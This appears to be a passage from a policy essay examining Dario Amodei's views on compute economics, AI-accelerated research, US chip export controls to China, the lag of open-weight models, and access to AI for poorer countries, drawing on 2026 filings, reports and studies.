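Patel replied that he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run a real country of human geniuses. If banks and drug companies were slow to hire them, he said, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on improving AI. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was spending the $1 trillion.

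Amodei's answer is in some tension with his 2025 essay. The part about bankruptcy is consistent, since bankruptcy is a financial limit. But he also told Patel that returns to training diminish, and that spending 70 percent of a $100 billion compute budget on training instead of 50 percent would produce a model only 1.4 times larger. On his illustrative curve, the extra $20 billion would add about 3 percentage points. In 2025 he had described those further points as so valuable that companies would pay almost anything for them.

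The two positions are compatible if the points are valuable but the revenue from them arrives late. Amodei's views on slow adoption imply this, and he allowed that a system completed in 2028 might not bring in trillions until 2030. Patel's objection still has force because the developer could use the geniuses itself without waiting for customers to adopt them. Amodei's willingness to wait suggests he expects the first such system to be less immediately useful than the phrase "country of geniuses" implies.

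Amodei illustrated the economics with a toy model. A company buys $100 billion of compute a year. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for training, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. If demand is higher than expected, the company uses more of the compute to serve customers, which raises profit but leaves less for research. If demand is lower, the spare compute goes to research and the company may lose money.

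Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 only partly match the toy model. Its November securities filing shows $17 billion of revenue, about 1.7 times You's figure for compute spending, compared with 1.5 times in the toy model. But it made an operating loss of $567 million, because it had more than $7 billion of other costs, such as staff, which the toy model leaves out.

Demand had also been higher than expected. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). In the toy model, higher demand should have raised profits, but Anthropic bought extra capacity at short notice and blamed the loss mainly on those expensive contracts. Kim had predicted in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that underestimating demand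 would hurt the company. Buying too little compute is less dangerous than buying too much, but making up the shortfall can be expensive.

Investors have loosened the financial limit on Anthropic's spending. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance data centres and chips that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders provided $4.5 billion of it without a guarantee from Broadcom, the chip supplier, but charged 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed debt. Borrowing spreads the cost over several years, but Anthropic still owes the lease payments if demand is lower than expected. By November its future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, had reached about $895 billion, or 13 times its annualised revenue. That is much closer to the kind of bet Patel had recommended.

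Spending can't grow at this pace indefinitely. Amodei told Patel that the industry's compute was tripling every year, but that he expected the economy to grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year even with powerful AI. At some point the cost of training each new model has to level off.

### When AI does the research

How fast costs fall also depends on how much AI speeds up the research that lowers them. In early 2026, Amodei estimated the speed-up from AI coding models at 15 to 20 percent. If costs were falling fourfold a year, 20 percent faster research would make them fall about 5.3-fold, and doubling the pace of research would make them fall sixteenfold.

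By the autumn, a doubling in the pace of AI progress looked realistic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers.

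In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks that AI's share of that acceleration is below half and argues that METR's estimate understates the contribution of research compute. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so his model makes the rate of progress proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, but if compute stayed fixed, labour would have to grow about 3.5 times to do the same. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments.

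OpenAI's data suggest an even sharper change in pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text from the company's codebase. On a logarithmic scale, their prediction error, or loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Improvement in general capability scores did not speed up nearly as much, so costs are probably not falling seven times as fast as before.

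Kaplan expects AI-assisted research to keep improving algorithms so quickly that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any training run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because the experiments behind each run need so much of it.

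## Who gets access to powerful AI as costs fall

As costs fall, more people can afford any given level of AI ability, but Amodei doesn't expect this to spread the strongest AI. In his account, the companies with the most chips put each saving into a better model, so they have a stronger one by the time others can afford the old one. He thinks powerful AI will take millions of chips to build, so at first probably only the few organisations with that many will have it.

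In his 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei was sure that several American companies would have enough chips by 2026–2027 but saw two possible outcomes, depending on whether China also got millions of them. If it did, the world would be "bipolar", with a country of geniuses on each side. He doubted that this balance would last, because China could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base. If China couldn't get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", with only the United States and its allies having such systems, at least for a while. That temporary lead might become a lasting one, since AI can help to build better AI. Amodei concluded that export controls would determine which outcome occurred, because nothing else could keep millions of chips out of China.

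DeepSeek's success seemed to count against this view, but Amodei attributed it to timing. He said several companies could build good reasoning models while reinforcement learning was still cheap to scale up, but he expected this "crossover point" to pass quickly. He also argued that smuggling could not make up for the controls, because it is possible to hide $1 billion of trade but hard to hide $10 billion, and a million chips would be physically difficult to smuggle.

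### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why existing AI abilities can spread while the leaders stay ahead. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, more developers can afford to train a model to any given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer gets a better model for the same budget (the performance effect). Large investors therefore tend to reach new abilities first.

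In Amodei's illustrative scaling curve, a developer with $1 million solves 20 percent of the coding tasks, and one with $100 million solves 60 percent. After a tenfold gain in efficiency they solve 40 and 80 percent, so the smaller developer has doubled its score but is still 40 points behind. Another tenfold gain takes the larger developer to 100 percent, and any further gains narrow the gap. Falling costs should therefore even out access to tasks that a model can get fully right, such as routine office work, but the larger developer can keep its advantage in contests like cyberattack and defence, where the result depends on being better than the opponent.

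Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open-weight models, argues that the price of a task collapses once an open model can do it. It adds that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and that many customers still pay for those models.

How far a follower lags behind the leader depends on the ratio between their compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer with a third of the leader's training compute reaches that ability about seven months after the leader, and one with a tenth reaches it about 15 months after.

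It is less clear that a lead compounds. If AI doubles the pace of research everywhere, a follower three months behind stays three months behind, although those months contain more progress. The lead grows only if the leader's research speeds up more than the follower's, which could happen if the follower is short of chips. In Tadepalli's model, a developer with the same labour as a rival but a tenth of the research compute progresses about 2.8 times more slowly. AI labour also runs on chips, which would widen the gap, but the follower can save effort by copying methods the leader has shown to work.

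### Objections to keeping chips from China

A shortage of American chips gives Chinese developers a reason to get more out of each chip and gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long opposed giving up that market and told Patel in April 2026 that doing so was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

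Amodei argued in 2025 that DeepSeek did not have far fewer resources than its American rivals, and that export controls were not the main reason for its innovations. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. His premise was that China is several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and that someone will probably build powerful AI in that time.

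*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips around the world because it can't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). But the Chinese government has also been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones, according to Parekh, so lifting American controls might not bring millions of chips into the country.

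Controls on chips also do little to stop finished models from spreading. Anyone can download an open-weight model. Through distillation, a developer can train its own model on a stronger model's outputs and gain some of its ability for much less than the original cost. If distillation works well enough, a company can't sell access to its best model without helping its competitors. Amodei's partial answer is that a copied model still needs chips to run. By Erdil's figures, 1,000 H100s could run about 2,000 to 4,600 copies of a model like GPT-4 or DeepSeek-V3, far fewer than the millions in Amodei's "country of geniuses."

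Pursuing a lasting lead may also make AI more dangerous. If two governments believe that whoever gets ahead will stay ahead, both have a reason to cut safety work, and the one behind has a reason to act before the gap becomes permanent. Amodei replies that a lead makes caution possible, because keeping chips from China gives democracies time to build AI more carefully. But he also wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, and during each one a rival three months behind could close most of the gap if it didn't follow the same rule.

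Patel objected that sharing technology with authoritarian countries has often benefited their people. Amodei wants to deny China military dominance but not the gains in science, medicine and living standards, so he would share what AI produces but not the means of building it. He also thinks AI, unlike earlier technologies, could remove a limit on autocrats' power over their own people. Autocrats have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. He wrote in 2026 that even a stable balance between great powers might leave each of them free to repress its population.

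That fear applies to anyone who controls a country of geniuses. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described Amodei's position as a preference for all-powerful American-owned AI over Chinese-owned AI. He has since conceded part of the point. In his 2026 essay, he ranks the Chinese government as the most serious threat, but he also lists democratic governments and AI companies, implicitly including his own, and calls for limits on both.

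### How far behind the released models are

Amodei's estimate that DeepSeek-V3 was 7 to 10 months behind American models was sound. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares open-weight models with the earliest closed model that scored equally, and puts the lag at 9.8 months. By the same measure, the gap has since shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it was released. On December 3, 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

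Recent results go against Amodei's forecast about the crossover point. Nearly two years after R1, several Chinese companies still release reasoning models within a few months of the best American ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests that the gap may be closing. Open models were about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they could complete, but that length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but Epoch AI found a similar average lag of four months for 2026.

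Other tests show a wider gap. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Public questions can leak into training data, and developers can tune a model to them, so the private results are probably a better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work, which is most of what Amodei's geniuses would do.

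### Why a large hardware gap has produced a small model gap

In 2025 Amodei expected the twofold or threefold difference in chips between DeepSeek and the major American companies to grow greatly, and it has. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. It estimates the site's power capacity from the size and number of its cooling units, and its chips from Huawei's sales. By this estimate, the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The 81,000 figure is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

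Chinese developers are much less than a year and a half behind, which is the gap we would expect if they trained their models with 14 times less compute. The gap is smaller partly because a single training run doesn't need the largest site in the world. At 40 percent utilisation, Horinger could finish a run of 10^26 operations, more than most of the 2026 Claude models needed, in about 36 days. American companies use most of their additional chips for experiments and for serving customers.

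Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the computing power they use in foreign data centres at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, or 12 Horingers. Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing this way, and Parekh reports that this computing was vital in training Kimi K3. Huawei had also sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s on Cottier and Bye's figures. Together, the two sources equal about 1.7 million H100s, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone, but many Chinese companies have to share them.

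Distillation narrows the gap further. According to Parekh, researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that the American lead was three to six months and could grow to nine if they completely lost access to American models' outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

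Finally, the comparisons count only publicly released models. Raschka puts Ergo about six months behind, counting from the public release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April, was already as capable as Ergo, the gap was about eight months. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell.

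The hardware gap would matter more once both sides had powerful AI, because it would determine how many copies each could run. By Erdil's figures, Horinger could run roughly 170,000 to 370,000 copies of a model, and Colossus 2 could run about 2.4 to 5.2 million copies of the same model.

### Chip rules and smuggling in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it relaxed the rules in January 2026 to allow individually licensed exports of Nvidia's H200. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Amodei's figures for DeepSeek imply a price of $20,000 per chip. At that price, Nvidia sold about 120,000 chips, more than twice DeepSeek's reported stock in 2025. In November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but did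 not say why or for how long.

Two days later, on November 19, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere now requires a licence if the supplier knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying American company. Parekh reports that Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia.

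The same rule formally removed a control on model weights that the US government had announced in January 2025 and then declined to enforce. The government also debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. American policy therefore restricts the chips that Chinese companies can use but leaves everyone free to download open-weight models.

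Evidence on smuggling is patchier. Parekh writes that Chinese developers got Nvidia's Blackwell chips from smugglers until a crackdown about a year ago, after which renting became more popular. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. This doesn't refute Amodei's claim that a million chips are too many to smuggle, but Chinese companies didn't have to smuggle that many while they could rent the equivalent abroad and buy others under licence. The new rule closes much of that gap in the controls, so the models that Chinese companies train in 2027 will be a better test of his argument.

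### Models that only some customers can use

A developer can restrict who uses a model, whatever its price. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to chosen organisations in April 2026 because the model was unusually good at exploiting software flaws, and it wanted those organisations to secure their systems first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called the model proof that AI had become a tool of "global and national strategic consequence". Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June, but Fable 5 passes some requests to a weaker model.

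A restricted release gives the organisations that receive a model time to prepare before its abilities spread. If open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, the organisations that received Mythos Preview had until about October or November to prepare before attackers could download a comparable model.

Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Such a law would protect the public from dangerous models, but unless it also covered use inside the company, the developer could keep using a blocked model for its own research. This would increase its advantage over everyone else, which is one of the dangers Amodei describes.

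### Access for poorer countries

Amodei compares AI to the mobile phone, which spread quickly even in very poor countries. The comparison works well for everyday uses. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the handset without a signal. Running a copy of a larger model all year would cost $3,000–4,000, more than the average income in much of sub-Saharan Africa. But a farmer or a clinic needs only a few minutes at a time, and the price of a given ability is falling quickly.

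A country can use AI without getting rich from it. Poor countries have often grown by combining cheap labour with foreign capital and knowledge, and AI that can do the same work makes cheap labour less valuable. Amodei told Patel he worried that very fast growth might be confined to Silicon Valley and the places connected to it. One of his proposals is to build data centres in Africa, as long as China doesn't own them.

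A data centre's location matters less than who may use it, since a customer in Nairobi can already use a model that runs in Virginia. Local ownership would give a country computing power that a foreign company couldn't withdraw. But at $38 billion a gigawatt, a large site costs more than the annual GDP of many African countries. A small site is more realistic. At the same rate, one with 1,000 H100s would cost about $53 million and could run a few thousand copies of a large model for hospitals, universities and government offices.

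Security policy could also limit access to powerful AI. The November rule has already added licence requirements for several middle-income countries because chips sent there could end up in China. Amodei similarly worries that undemocratic governments could seize large data centres in their countries and use the AI inside for their own purposes.
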